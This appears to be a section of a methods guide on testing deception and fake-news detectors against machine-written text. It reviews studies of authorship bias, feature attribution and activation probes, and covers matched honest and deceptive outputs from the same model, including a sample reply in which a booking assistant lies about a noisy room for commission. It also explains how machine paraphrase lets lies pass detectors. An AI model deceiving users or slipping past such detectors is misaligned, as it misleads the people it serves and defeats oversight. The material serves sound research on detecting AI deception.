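In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) make the comparison that the earlier study lacked. They trained the same ten types of detector on different mixtures of human and machine articles, including one with no machine text, and tested each detector on human truths, machine truths, human fakes and machine fakes. Each figure below is the share of articles that RoBERTa-Large flagged as fake on GossipCop++.

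| Truths in training | Fakes in training | Human truths | Reworded truths | Human fakes | Machine fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | 16% | 20% | 78% | 85% |
| All human | One-third machine | 23% | 78% | 80% | over 99% |
| Half machine | All human | 24% | 3% | 80% | 20% |
| All machine | All human | 71% | 5% | 92% | 4% |

When the detector was trained only on human text, rewording raised its false-alarm rate by four percentage points. Replacing a third of the fake training articles with ChatGPT's raised the false-alarm rate on reworded true articles from 20% to 78%, close to the 76% in the earlier study. When the machine articles in training were all true, the detector passed nearly every reworded true article but caught only 20% of the machine fakes. That share fell to 4% when all the true training articles were machine-worded.

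RoBERTa-Large is typical. Of the ten detectors trained only on human articles, four flagged true articles more often after a machine reworded them, and six flagged them less often. The change in flagging rate ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 4, and averaged almost exactly zero. So for truthful celebrity news, the supposed bias against machine text disappears when the training data contain no machine text.

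Eight of the ten human-trained detectors caught ChatGPT's fake stories more often than human ones, and the average difference across all ten was about 6 points. Su, Cardie and Nakov see this as a sign of an inherent bias, but ChatGPT's fakes differed from the human ones in what they claimed as well as how they were worded. Given a headline about Kim Kardashian and Kanye West installing a panic room, for example, ChatGPT wrote a story in which they also added a home spa. The 6-point difference may therefore have nothing to do with style. A cleaner test would use ChatGPT paraphrases of the human fakes.

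The detectors in the second row of the table did not respond to authorship alone either. RoBERTa-Large flagged 78% of the reworded truths and over 99% of the machine fakes, but a program that only recognised ChatGPT's style would have flagged both at the same rate. RoBERTa-Large had evidently learned something that separated true from false machine articles, though this could be another shortcut, such as the fakes' shorter length.

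The human-trained detectors' results also change how the earlier PolitiFact++ result should be read. Machine wording made the true articles in that dataset look more truthful to eight of the ten detectors. RoBERTa-Large, for example, flagged 69% of the human truths as fake but only 26% of the reworded ones. One possible reason is that the human truths are about ten times as long as the human fakes on average, while ChatGPT's versions are shorter. The detectors may have flagged the originals because they were so unlike the celebrity news in the training data.

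In the earlier study, RoBERTa-Large flagged 70% of the human truths and 74% of the reworded ones as fake. Removing the machine fakes from training made almost no difference to the human truths but lowered the false-alarm rate on reworded truths by 48 points. Two large effects seem to have nearly cancelled out in the earlier study. The unusual originals had a high false-alarm rate for other reasons, and training on machine fakes raised the rate for the reworded versions to a similar level. The test had only 97 reworded articles, but chance is very unlikely to explain a drop that large. A small gap between human and machine truths is therefore weak evidence that authorship doesn't matter.

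### Human lies that pass after rewording

The ModernBERT detector of Pfründer and colleagues allows a closer test of lie detection because it learned only from people's recalled and invented stories. Its AUC was 0.86 on the held-back Hippocorpus stories. The researchers selected the 262 of these that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, a little over half of which were deceptive. They then asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, to paraphrase all of them while keeping the meaning and staying within 20 words of the original length. Some stories were paraphrased more than once, and 308 paraphrases remained after the researchers excluded 22 that were too short.

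After machine rewording, 35.4% of the lies that the detector had caught passed as true. The detector now judged 0.8% of the truths deceptive, which at this sample size must be a single text. Its average confidence in its original verdict fell by 32 percentage points for the lies and by only one point for the truths. The 2023 study became well known for the opposite error, in which honest articles looked fake after a machine had reworded them.

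Some of the change in the lies' scores may be regression to the mean, as the researchers acknowledge, because a story's score depends partly on incidental phrasing. A lie might average 0.7 if its author told it many times, with some versions scoring 0.5 and others 0.9. Only the versions above 0.8 could enter this test, so any rewording would tend to bring the score back towards 0.7, and sometimes below 0.5, even if the new wording were not machine-like.

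*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) shows how large this effect can be even when the text stays the same. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose language model, wrongly judged 249 truthful entertainment articles to be fake. When Lai reran those articles with the same prompt, the model judged 94 of them (38%) to be real. Because Lai had selected only mistakes, any instability in the verdicts was bound to look like an improvement. A fine-tuned classifier like ModernBERT normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its instability shows up only when the wording changes and is easy to mistake for an effect of the paraphrase.

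The scores for the truths suggest that regression to the mean isn't the whole explanation. Pfründer and colleagues selected the truths with the same confidence rule as the lies, so regression should have pulled their scores towards the middle too, but they barely moved. This would make sense if Llama's wording pushed every text towards "truthful". That push would add to regression for lies but work against it for truths, whose scores were already near the truthful end and would have little room to go further.

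The argument is not conclusive, because a percentage-point scale compresses changes near its ends. In log-odds, the scale on which a detector adds up evidence, a fall in confidence from 99% to 95% is as large as a fall from 80% to 43%. If the selected truths had started much closer to 100% than the lies, the same regression could have reversed the detector's verdict on many lies and hardly any truths. Comparing the changes in log-odds would show whether this happened. A tester can avoid most of the problem by paraphrasing every statement in the test set, including those the detector misclassified or classified with low confidence.

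It is also hard to say how much of the shift was specific to a machine, because the experiment had no plain paraphrases by people. Careful rewriting by a person might also make an invented story look more truthful. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that retelling, translating or summarising a lie could have a similar effect. A tester who wants to isolate machine authorship should therefore have people paraphrase some of the same texts under the same instructions. If human paraphrases lower the detection rate by 20 points and machine paraphrases by 35, only the 15-point difference can be attributed to the machine.

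Llama may also not represent other models, because the researchers chose it from three candidates as the best at deliberately disguising statements. Such disguise got more lies past the detector than plain paraphrase did.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the detector would miss a model's own lies. People invented these stories and Llama only reworded them, so any traces of deception came from the human authors. A model that lies on its own behalf might leave different traces or none. The experiment does show, for one detector and one paraphrasing model, that a low score on machine-worded text is poor evidence of honesty. Someone could run an invented insurance claim through a language model just to improve the English, and a detector that would have flagged the original might then miss it.

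### Why the direction depends on the training data

The two opposite errors have a common explanation in the way a detector computes its score. In the logistic regression model, if rewording changes each count xᵢ by an amount Δxᵢ, the log-odds of a "deceptive" verdict change by

w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₖΔxₖ

How the counts change depends on the original text and the model that rewords it, while the weights come from the detector's training data. The sign of the sum depends on both, so the same paraphrase can raise one detector's deception score and lower another's.

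Suppose a paraphrase lengthens the average sentence by six words and removes two uses of "I". One detector learned from its corpus that long sentences and "I" both indicate truth, with weights of −0.10 per word and −0.15 per "I". The longer sentences contribute −0.6 and the missing pronouns +0.3, so the text moves towards "truthful" by 0.3. A second detector was trained on a corpus where sentence length was unrelated to honesty. It has the same weight for "I" but zero weight for length, so it moves the same paraphrase towards "deceptive" by 0.3. Fine-tuned language models don't have such a simple list of weights, but they too can only apply patterns that separated the labels in their training data.

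When a detector is trained only on human text, machine wording shifts its score toward whichever group of human writers, truthful or deceptive, the wording resembles. In the stories that Pfründer and colleagues used, Llama's paraphrases apparently resembled the truthful group. In the celebrity news, ChatGPT's paraphrases did not consistently resemble either group.

When machine text is part of the training data, the labels attached to it largely decide the direction. Suppose a detector can recognise machine wording, and leave its other evidence aside. The best use it can make of that wording during training is to add

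log(share of deceptive texts that are machine-worded / share of truthful texts that are machine-worded)

to the log-odds. If 30% of the deceptive training texts and 10% of the truthful ones are machine-worded, this adds log 3, or 1.1, enough to raise a score from 0.5 to 0.75. In the data of Su and colleagues, the shares were 50% and zero. The ratio then has no upper limit, and machine wording becomes conclusive evidence of a fake. Using machine text only among the truths reverses the sign, which fits the last two rows of the table of training mixtures. With no machine text in training, both shares are zero and the formula gives no answer.

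Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested this mechanism more directly. They had a small Llama model reword both true and false texts from 16 collections of misinformation, using general requests such as "paraphrase". They then arranged the data so that rewording was linked to the label in training, but that link no longer held in the test. Average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 17.3% for a BERT-based detector and from 80.2% to 11.2% for a DeBERTa-based one. Accuracy this far below chance means the detectors relied on a pattern that usually gave the wrong answer in the test.

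The damage came from the misleading link between wording and label. When Wan and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on reworded texts without that link, performance changed only slightly, so rewording had not simply made the texts unreadable or erased the differences between true and false ones. Two language models that received a prompt instead of training on these data lost only a few points (from 53.9% to 52.6% for Mistral and from 58.8% to 54.8% for Llama 3), though neither had been much better than guessing to begin with.

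A detector may have learned to associate machine wording with deception even if its builders believe they used only human text. Some online participants in DEFABEL used text generators. If participants do this more often when asked to invent a story than when asked to recall one, machine wording becomes a sign of deception in the corpus. Statements from 2011 can't contain ChatGPT's prose, but if a detector was trained on text collected since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a tester should ask how its builders screened for generated text.

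Newer language models can also act as judges without training on labelled statements. Lai tested four models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 50 truthful entertainment articles, before and after DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the articles in the style of hard news. GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate rose from 22% to 32%. DeepSeek's stayed at 10%, although six verdicts changed, three in each direction. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged few articles in either version.

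The rise for GPT-5.2 is suggestive at best. Seven articles gained a "fake" verdict and two lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The rewriting also deliberately changed the genre, so it was not a plain paraphrase. Many of DeepSeek's verdicts changed when Lai ran the same articles again, so a tester who uses a prompted model as the judge should score every original at least twice. The rate at which verdicts change between identical runs gives a baseline for the changes after rewording. These judges have no labelled training set to inspect, so the tester has to measure the direction of any authorship effect for each one.

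## Find the features that move the score: fluency, hedging, length and detail

By measuring an authorship effect, a tester learns how far machine wording moves a detector's score, but not which part of the wording is responsible. The remedy depends on the cause. A word limit in the prompt may remove most of the effect if the model's texts are just longer than people's, but an effect caused by vocabulary is likely to return with the next prompt.

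### Splitting the shift by feature

In a linear detector, such as a logistic regression, rewording a text changes its log-odds by the sum of each feature's weight times the change in that feature. Similarly, if w lists the weights and d lists the average feature differences between truthful machine texts and truthful human ones, the two groups' average log-odds differ by w·d. A feature therefore contributes to this difference only if its average differs between the two groups and it has a nonzero weight in the detector.

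Suppose a model's truthful texts are longer and more detailed than people's and contain fewer hedges (words such as "perhaps" that weaken a claim). The detector associates detail with truth and hedges with deception, and gives length almost no weight.

| Feature | Human truths | Machine truths | Difference d | Weight w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details per 100 words | 4 | 7 | +3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
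| Hedges per 100 words | 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Length in words | 120 | 170 | +50 | +0.002 | +0.1 |

The total is −0.9, enough to lower a score of 0.5 to 0.29. A reader would probably notice the extra length first, but it contributes least. Detail moves the score more than hedges do, even though hedges have the largest weight, so comparing the weights alone would be misleading.

If the weight for length were 0.02, its contribution would be +1.0 and the total would be zero, so the tester would find no authorship effect on average. But if someone then told the model to keep to 120 words, the contribution from length would vanish and a score of 0.5 would fall to 0.27. Calculating each contribution is therefore useful even when the total is small.

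Studies of machine style usually measure only d. In the main part of their experiment, Pfründer and colleagues had people and Llama try to make lies look truthful and truths look deceptive, with up to ten attempts per statement and feedback from the detector. They measured 30 linguistic cues before and after the rewriting. A logistic regression on these cues distinguished Llama's rewrites from the originals with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.73 for people's rewrites. Llama evidently changed a great deal at once. But ModernBERT has no separate weight for each cue, so we can't tell from these results which changes lowered its scores.

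### Linking a feature to the score

Attribution divides a score among the features that produced it. For a linear detector, the contributions in the table above do this exactly, but they can still mislead when features rise and fall together. If longer texts nearly always contain more details, training can put the weight on either length or detail and get almost the same scores, and a retrained copy might divide the weight differently. For fine-tuned language models, attribution methods usually divide the score among the words of the text. They may show that "perhaps" raised a score, but they don't directly show the effect of a property such as sentence length, which doesn't belong to any single word.

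A tester can instead check whether the score changes most in the texts where a feature changes most. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) used a similar method in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They trained detectors of machine authorship on text from one model, prompt style or genre, tested them on others, and correlated accuracy with shifts in 80 linguistic features. Some correlations exceeded 0.7 in particular settings, but no feature explained the results in all of them. With 80 features and a 5% significance threshold, about four would pass by chance in any one setting. Even a real correlation might come from another feature that changed at the same time.

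Removing a feature and retraining the detector seems more direct. Su and colleagues tried this on GossipCop++ with a logistic regression that used measures of style, complexity, emotion and other properties of news. They kept only the features that did not differ significantly between fake news written by humans and by machines.

| Share flagged as fake | All features | After removal |
|---|---|---|
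| Human truths | 23% | 28% |
| Human fakes | 47% | 54% |
| Machine fakes | 96% | 87% |

The researchers interpret the change as a reduction in bias. However, the new model flagged both true and false human articles more often, by similar amounts. It was hardly better at telling them apart, with average accuracy across the two groups rising from 62.2% to 62.7%. On PolitiFact++, it caught 75% of human fakes, up from 70%, without more false alarms, but that is only about five more of the 97 fakes.

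Even after features were removed, the model still caught far more machine fakes than human ones. Features that show no significant difference individually can reveal authorship in combination, though ChatGPT's fakes may also have been easier to catch because of what they claimed. The test included no truthful machine articles, so it can't show whether removing features reduced false alarms on machine text.

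With any detector, a tester can also remove a feature from the text, for instance by deleting the hedges, and compare the scores before and after. This shows how the hedges affected that detector's score, but the edit can change the claim. Removing the hedge from "The pool may be closed on Mondays" makes the claim stronger and possibly false, so a person should check the edited texts before they go back into the truthful group.

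A baseline with one or a few features shows how much of a task simple counts can solve. Horne and Adali (2017), in *This Just In*, separated real from fake news with 71% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, using only the number of nouns, the repetitiveness of the vocabulary, the word count and the number of quotations. A detector that got 72% on the same articles might have learned little more than those counts, or something quite different. If its advantage over guessing disappears when it compares articles of similar length, it was probably relying on length.

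### Length and fluency

Some research supports machine text's reputation for wordiness. *Master of Deceit* (Trinh, Zarin and Rezapour, 2025) compared human deception with deception by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in reviews and interviews. The models' deceptive texts were wordier and more formal and used more sophisticated vocabulary, while people's referred to other people more often and sounded more conversational. The human interviews were transcribed speech, so part of the difference may be between speech and writing. Both groups of texts were also deceptive, so a feature that distinguishes them may not help to distinguish either from the truth.

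Other models and tasks give the opposite result for length. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), human texts averaged 883 words, ChatGPT's 482 and GPT-4's 386. The human texts also varied far more in length, with a standard deviation of 1,011 words compared with 74 for ChatGPT's. A detector that flags both very short and very long texts could therefore flag human texts more often than ChatGPT's, even if their average lengths matched.

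Length can also differ between true and false texts by the same model. In *MegaFake* (2024), one model's fake articles based on GossipCop averaged 398 words and its legitimate ones 263. The legitimate texts summarized news, whereas the fakes were manipulated versions of articles, so the difference in length may well come from the task.

Matching the number of words leaves much of the style free to change. The rewrites that Llama produced for Pfründer and colleagues were only 1.5 words longer than the originals on average. But they had 4.3 fewer sentences and 34 more syllables. The reading grade, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, rose by 7.9. Its standard formula is

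grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The average word gained 0.26 syllables, which accounts for 3.1 of the 7.9 grades added. The other 4.8 would require sentences to be about 12 words longer. People's rewrites rose by 3.2 grades, almost entirely because their sentences got longer. In one example from Pfründer and colleagues, the human participant made sentences long by joining clauses with commas where full stops belonged. A higher reading grade can therefore come from polished prose or from poor punctuation, so a tester interested in fluency should record sentence length, word length and grammatical errors separately.

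The increase in complexity fits the direction of the authorship effect in that experiment. The cognitive-load account predicts that liars write more simply, so a detector that learned this pattern from people would tend to classify Llama's more complex prose as truthful. It is unknown whether ModernBERT had learned this pattern.

### Hedging

Researchers often count hedges with a word list. The one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and all forms of "seem" and "appear". The program matches whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may", and it ignores a match if a word such as "not" shortly precedes it. The list suited that study's material, but in a hotel review it would count "we could walk to the lake" as a hedge, although the sentence expresses no doubt. Anyone who borrows such a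 list should read a sample of the matches.

Machine fakes in GossipCop++ probably contain more hedges than human fakes or human truths, although the comparison that Su and colleagues published lists fewer. The researchers probably reversed the signs throughout. The same comparison lists machine fakes as the longest of the three groups, whereas their later study of these datasets found them the shortest. For PolitiFact++, it lists human fakes as longer than human truths, although the truths are about ten times as long. If the signs are reversed, human truths in GossipCop++ had the fewest hedges and machine fakes the most, so a detector that had learned to associate hedging with human fakes would tend to suspect ChatGPT's articles too.

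A more recent study found that whether models hedge more than people depends on the kind of hedge and on which people they are compared with. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bakhshi separated genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without tying the doubt to any evidence. Per 100 sentences, experts used 28 genuine markers, models 24 and non-experts 18. Models used 11 markers of performed hesitancy per 100 sentences, and each human group used 6.

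The two kinds of marker total 36 for models, 34 for experts and 24 for non-experts. So the models hedged about as much as experts but 50% more than non-experts, who are closer to the people in most deception corpora. The prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which probably raised their count of genuine markers. Bakhshi also used a language model to label the markers and did not formally check its reliability against human coders.

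Genre may matter just as much. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) measured a related habit, emphatic self-correction of the form "not X, but Y", in three sizes of Claude. The models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words in informal answers to questions and 26.4 times in promotional text. People used it 8.2 times in informal answers, though the difference from the models was only borderline significant. These figures don't count hedges, but a twentyfold range within one family of models is a good reason to measure d in the genre where the detector will be used.

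The link between hedging and deception can even reverse between two sets of texts by one model. Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, had Google's Gemma 2 paraphrase human truths and lies and also write its own truthful and deceptive reviews and opinions. Hedges were more common in the deceptive texts in two of the paraphrased datasets, but more common in the truthful texts in one set that Gemma wrote from scratch. Any weight a detector gives to hedging would therefore help on one of these kinds of text and hurt on the other.

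### Detail

Detail is harder to interpret because the word can refer to several features that move in different directions. Pfründer and colleagues calculated a reality-monitoring score meant to be higher for memories of real events. It adds the percentages of words about perception, context (space, movement and time) and emotion, then subtracts the percentage about thinking. The score rose by 0.81 when people tried to make lies look truthful and fell by 2.96 when they tried to make truths look deceptive. Llama raised it in both cases, by 2.26 and 2.57.

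The components show that Llama does not fill its prose with the kind of detail that real memories contain, although this result might suggest that it does. The change in emotional words below is calculated from the formula and the other figures.

| Component | Average change in Llama's rewrites | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Space, movement and time | −2.1 | −2.1 |
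| Emotion | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Thinking | −1.8 | +1.8 |

The score rose because Llama added emotional words and cut words about thinking. It also used fewer words for space, movement and time, gave fewer specific times and numbers, and chose less concrete vocabulary. In one story about a day out with a niece, it dropped the 9am meeting time and added that the weather brought joy and the day created lasting memories. Such a rewrite would therefore tend to be rated more truthful by a detector based on sensory and emotional words, but more deceptive by one based on checkable times and numbers.

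The dropped time also shows a weakness in the check on meaning. Raters judged whether each rewrite fitted a three-sentence summary of the story, and a missing 9am would rarely change that judgment. To confirm that a paraphrase makes the same claims, a tester should compare it with the full original. Plain paraphrases would also be better for measuring the cues, because these rewrites were attempts to change the detector's verdict.

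Papantoniou and colleagues found signs that a model's lies can be less specific than its truths. Gemma's deceptive texts tended to use more vague words and adverbs and to be easier to read, as several theories of human deception predict. They also tended to be more positive, so the emotional words that raise a reality-monitoring score would count as a sign of lying here. The differences were larger than in human writing. Only two of the ten human datasets had any feature with at least a moderate difference between truths and lies, while most sets of Gemma's texts had several. Gemma's cues also varied little between languages and cultures, unlike people's.

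These differences may not appear when a model lies for a reason of its own. Gemma was prompted to use the linguistic markers appropriate to truth or deception, so the experiment mainly tested what it had learned about them. Many of the reviewed products had invented names, so even the "truthful" reviews described things that did not exist.

The exaggerated cues did not make Gemma's lies easy to detect, either. Papantoniou and colleagues had fine-tuned several language models as lie detectors on about 27,000 human statements. On the reviews that Gemma wrote from scratch, these detectors generally performed at or below the baseline, possibly because they gave little weight to the cues that Gemma exaggerated.

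The hardest case is a feature that is both a real cue to lying and a sign of machine writing. Suppose a detector flags every text with fewer than five checkable details per 100 words. The table gives typical counts for people and for two models.

| Cell | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human truths | 6 | 6 |
| Human lies | 4 | 4 |
| Machine truths | 9 | 9 |
| Machine lies | 7 | 9 |

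The detector would classify the typical lie from either model as truthful. Raising the cutoff to eight for machine text would fix this for model A, because its lies still contain less detail than its truths. But no cutoff would work for model B, because its lies contain as much detail as its truths.

Removing detail from the detector would eliminate this authorship effect for both models, but it would also make the detector worse at catching human lies. Suppose detail separates human truths from lies by 0.5 standard deviations, and the detector's other cues, which are independent of detail, separate them by 0.4. Together they separate the groups by √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64, which gives an AUC of 0.67 on human text if scores are normally distributed. Without detail, the AUC falls to 0.61. Detail also helps detect model A's lies but not model B's, so removing it would weaken the detector on A's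 text but not on B's. The two models differ only in the last row of the table, so a tester cannot tell which kind of model they have from human texts or paraphrases of true statements.

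## Compare honest and deceptive outputs from the same model

Models A and B in the last example differ only in how they lie, so the tester needs lies from the model itself. The best comparison for each lie is a matched honest output, a truthful text by the same model for the same task and in the same format. The model's usual fluency and vocabulary should shift both scores by about the same amount, so subtracting one score from the other should remove most of the effect of machine authorship.

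The prompt that produces the lie can also change the style of the reply, so any remaining difference between the honest and deceptive outputs may not be an effect of deception. Most of the work in building matched pairs goes into preventing these style changes.

### Building the pairs

The tester starts with questions on which a belief check has confirmed what the model thinks. The honest and false answers should come from the same version of the model, in the same format and length range, with the same sampling settings. The main sampling setting, temperature, controls how randomly the model picks each word, so lies sampled at a higher temperature than truths would have more varied wording for a reason unrelated to lying. If a reply falls outside the length range, the tester should drop both it and its paired answer, and report how often this happened with lies and with truths. Otherwise,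 if the model elaborates when it lies, the test might exclude its most typical lies without anyone noticing.

Getting the model to lie in only one of the two cases is harder. One option is to instruct it. Varied Deception, a test set by Cooney and colleagues, pairs each trivia question once with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that encourage lying. With so many prompts, no single phrase marks the lies. But the two kinds of prompt still differ, and a reply may contain signs of which kind the model received.

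Another option is to give the model an incentive to deceive, then sort its replies into honest and deceptive ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares this method with direct instruction on Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a scenario and a relevant fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive, and that instruction determined the label. In the spontaneous set, the prompt contained only an incentive to deceive, and another language model labelled each reply by its content.

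Luikham then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its words. The table gives their best AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed replies | Tested on spontaneous replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous replies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

A probe could get the perfect score on instructed replies by recognising the instruction rather than detecting deception. Luikham also tested a probe on the spontaneous set just before each reply began. Its AUC was only 0.604, so the prompts alone were a weak guide to which replies would be lies. The study covers one model, and its automatic judge agreed with hand labels in 85% of cases for fabrication and 82% for omission.

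A tester can pair honest and false replies to the same question by sampling each prompt many times and keeping the questions that produce both. The prompts in each pair are then identical, but the test covers only questions the model answers inconsistently, so the result may not apply where the model lies every time. The remaining option is to keep the instructions and the motive fixed and change the facts, so that the same sales pitch is true of one hotel and false of another.

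Whatever the method, the honest texts should be written to persuade as strongly as the deceptive ones. Otherwise, a detector that responds to persuasion may seem to recognise lying. DEFABEL solved this for human writers by having all of them write persuasive arguments. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with models, having each one argue for both right and wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions. An automatic evaluator then checked that each text argued for the assigned option, did not mention the other options, and used persuasive, formal language.

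A filter like this can undo the matching. The models followed their instructions less well when they argued for wrong answers, so the filter is likely to remove more lies than truths and leave the more competent lies. Dropping both members of a pair when either fails reduces this imbalance. Boxo and colleagues also acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on instruction may not be true deception. But in their design the models argue for both right and wrong answers, so a detector can't succeed just by recognizing argument.

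If the lies come from a role-played character, the honest replies should too. The tester should also choose questions so that "yes" is the true answer to about half of them. If every lie were a "yes" and every truth a "no", a detector could learn to flag every "yes".

The last step is to check whether the replies reveal their prompts. The tester removes the prompts and trains a simple classifier to tell the lies from the truths, using features such as length, punctuation and opening words. A high AUC may reflect differences between the prompts or real signs of lying. To separate the two, the tester can use both kinds of prompt with questions that give the model no reason to lie, such as what time breakfast starts, and keep only the truthful replies. If the classifier can still tell which prompt produced them, the prompts themselves change the replies. For example, if the AUC is 0.85 for lies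 against truths and 0.80 for truthful replies under the two prompts, differences between the prompts could explain most of the classifier's ability to tell lies from truths.

### A good pair and a bad one

Suppose a hotel's booking assistant earns a commission on each reservation, and a guest asks whether room 12 is quiet. To create the matched pair, the tester runs the same prompt twice, changing only one line of the fact sheet. In one version, guests in room 12 rarely complain about noise. In the other, trains pass under the window until 1 a.m. and guests complain every week. When asked neutrally, the model repeats whichever version it was given.

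| Pair | Honest reply | Deceptive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | "Yes, you should sleep well in room 12. It is at the end of the corridor, away from the lift, and few guests mention noise. Shall I hold it for Friday at €95?" | "Yes, room 12 is a good choice for light sleepers. It is on the top floor, far from the bar, and guests rarely complain about noise. Would you like it for Friday at €95?" |
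| Badly matched | "No. Trains pass until 1 a.m." | "Ah, my dear guest! (He smooths his waistcoat.) Room 12 is a haven of perfect peace, the jewel of our humble house, where you will hear nothing all night but your own sweet dreams!" |

The matched replies have 33 and 34 words. Both recommend the room, give reasons and ask for the booking, and a reader without the fact sheet couldn't tell which is the lie. If a detector gives the lie a higher score in most of several hundred such pairs, it is probably detecting something connected with lying in this setting. The tester should still vary the hidden problem (a smell, a broken lift, building work), or the detector may only learn to recognize how the model avoids mentioning trains.

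Both of the badly matched replies concern the room above the railway. The honest one answers a request for the truth in one line, and the lie answers a request to play a sly hotelier who will say anything for a booking. They differ in length, genre, punctuation, persuasiveness and whether the answer is yes or no, so a program that flagged exclamation marks would classify this pair correctly.

Both outputs in a matched pair answer the same question, so the tester can compare their scores and report the percentage of pairs in which the lie scores higher. Random scoring would give about 50%. If the lie scores higher in 60% of 200 pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way. A much smaller test could easily miss a weak signal.

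### An early version of the test

Researchers first used this kind of comparison on language models when GPT-2 was new. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, could tell harmful uses of a model from legitimate ones. A detector that only recognises machine text would flag both an honest journalist and a forger if they used the same autocomplete tool.

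For their main dataset, they took CNN articles that came with questions and had Grover, a model that writes news, add a one-sentence answer to each article. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.78 on a sample of 100 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The true answers represent a responsible user, who accepts only true suggestions, and the false ones represent a malicious user, who accepts only false suggestions. The detector was a version of Grover fine-tuned to separate the two groups.

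In the second dataset, a program inverted statements in New York Times articles. It deleted some uses of "not" or "no" and added the same number elsewhere, in places where GPT-2 assigned a negation a high probability. The fine-tuned detector then had to tell the altered articles from the originals.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True and false machine answers | 71% |
| The same, always choosing the more common label | 51% |
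| The same, using only the length of the answer | 56% |
| False machine answers of up to ten words | 62% |
| Machine and human answers | 83% |
| Original articles and articles with two inversions | 53% |
| Original articles and articles with six or ten inversions | 65% |

The detector caught 71% of false answers of any length, and length explains part of that rate. A single false statement made an answer false, so false answers tended to be longer. The 62% also seems to cover only false answers, which makes it comparable to the 71%. The detector caught fewer lies when it had less text to read.

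The gap between 71% and 83% suggests that authorship was easier to detect than falsity, but the 83% doesn't measure authorship alone. Schuster and colleagues apparently kept the false machine answers and replaced the true ones with human answers, which were phrases copied word for word from the articles. The two groups therefore differed in author, truth and format. In another, more informative test, they had GPT-2 add a single sentence to human articles, and the detector distinguished these from fully human articles with 95% accuracy.

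The inverted articles are not matched outputs either, since people wrote almost all the words in both groups and the program edited only the false versions. Clumsy edits could have made the false versions easier to detect. The detector still did little better than chance with two inversions.

Schuster and colleagues also tested people on about 100 examples from each dataset. For the machine answers, one volunteer had only the text and got an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer could consult outside sources and got 0.84. With one person in each condition, some of the gap may be due to individual skill, but it makes sense that looking up facts works better than judging style. On articles with two inversions, people got an F1 of 0.74 with the negations highlighted. They recognised 91% of the originals but only 59% of the altered articles. In 40% of the cases they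 got wrong, the added negation had not changed the meaning, so some of these mistakes may be errors in the labels.

Schuster and colleagues concluded from these results that people change their style when they deceive, whereas language models write in the same style whether the content is true or false. That conclusion needs care today, partly because the models are old and partly because the labels record whether an answer was correct, not whether it was deceptive. Grover had no motive to deceive, and nobody checked what it believed, so its false answers were ordinary errors that a malicious user might have chosen to publish. The experiment is good evidence that a 2019 model's mistakes looked much like its correct answers, but weak evidence about a model that knows the answer and says something else.

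Newer results are mixed. Papantoniou and colleagues found exaggerated cues in lies that Gemma 2 was asked to write, which contradicts the idea of a constant style. But after Llama 3.3 had tried to make each statement look like its opposite, Pfründer and colleagues' detector, trained on human text, judged 91% of the lies and 96% of the truths to be truthful. A tester therefore can't assume that a current model's lies share the style of its truths, or that they don't. The 2019 accuracies are out of date, but comparing true and false text from the same model is still the right approach.

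### The same control for activation probes

Poor matching can also mislead probes, although they read activations instead of wording. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows this by testing eight earlier probes on three models. Each model played 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The questions had yes-or-no answers, split about equally between the two. The model answered each question in one short sentence, once as the character and once as a helpful assistant, which produced 8,916 responses in all.

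The researchers count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says by default, even if the character it is playing would believe it. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such role-play is deception. Strictly speaking, the experiment therefore tests whether probes can recognise statements the assistant would reject.

Most of the earlier probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when each answer followed its own prompt. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore used a shared-persona design, which puts both answers after the same character prompt. A flat-earther's prompt, for instance, comes before the claim that the Earth is flat in one example and before the assistant's claim that it is round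 in the other.

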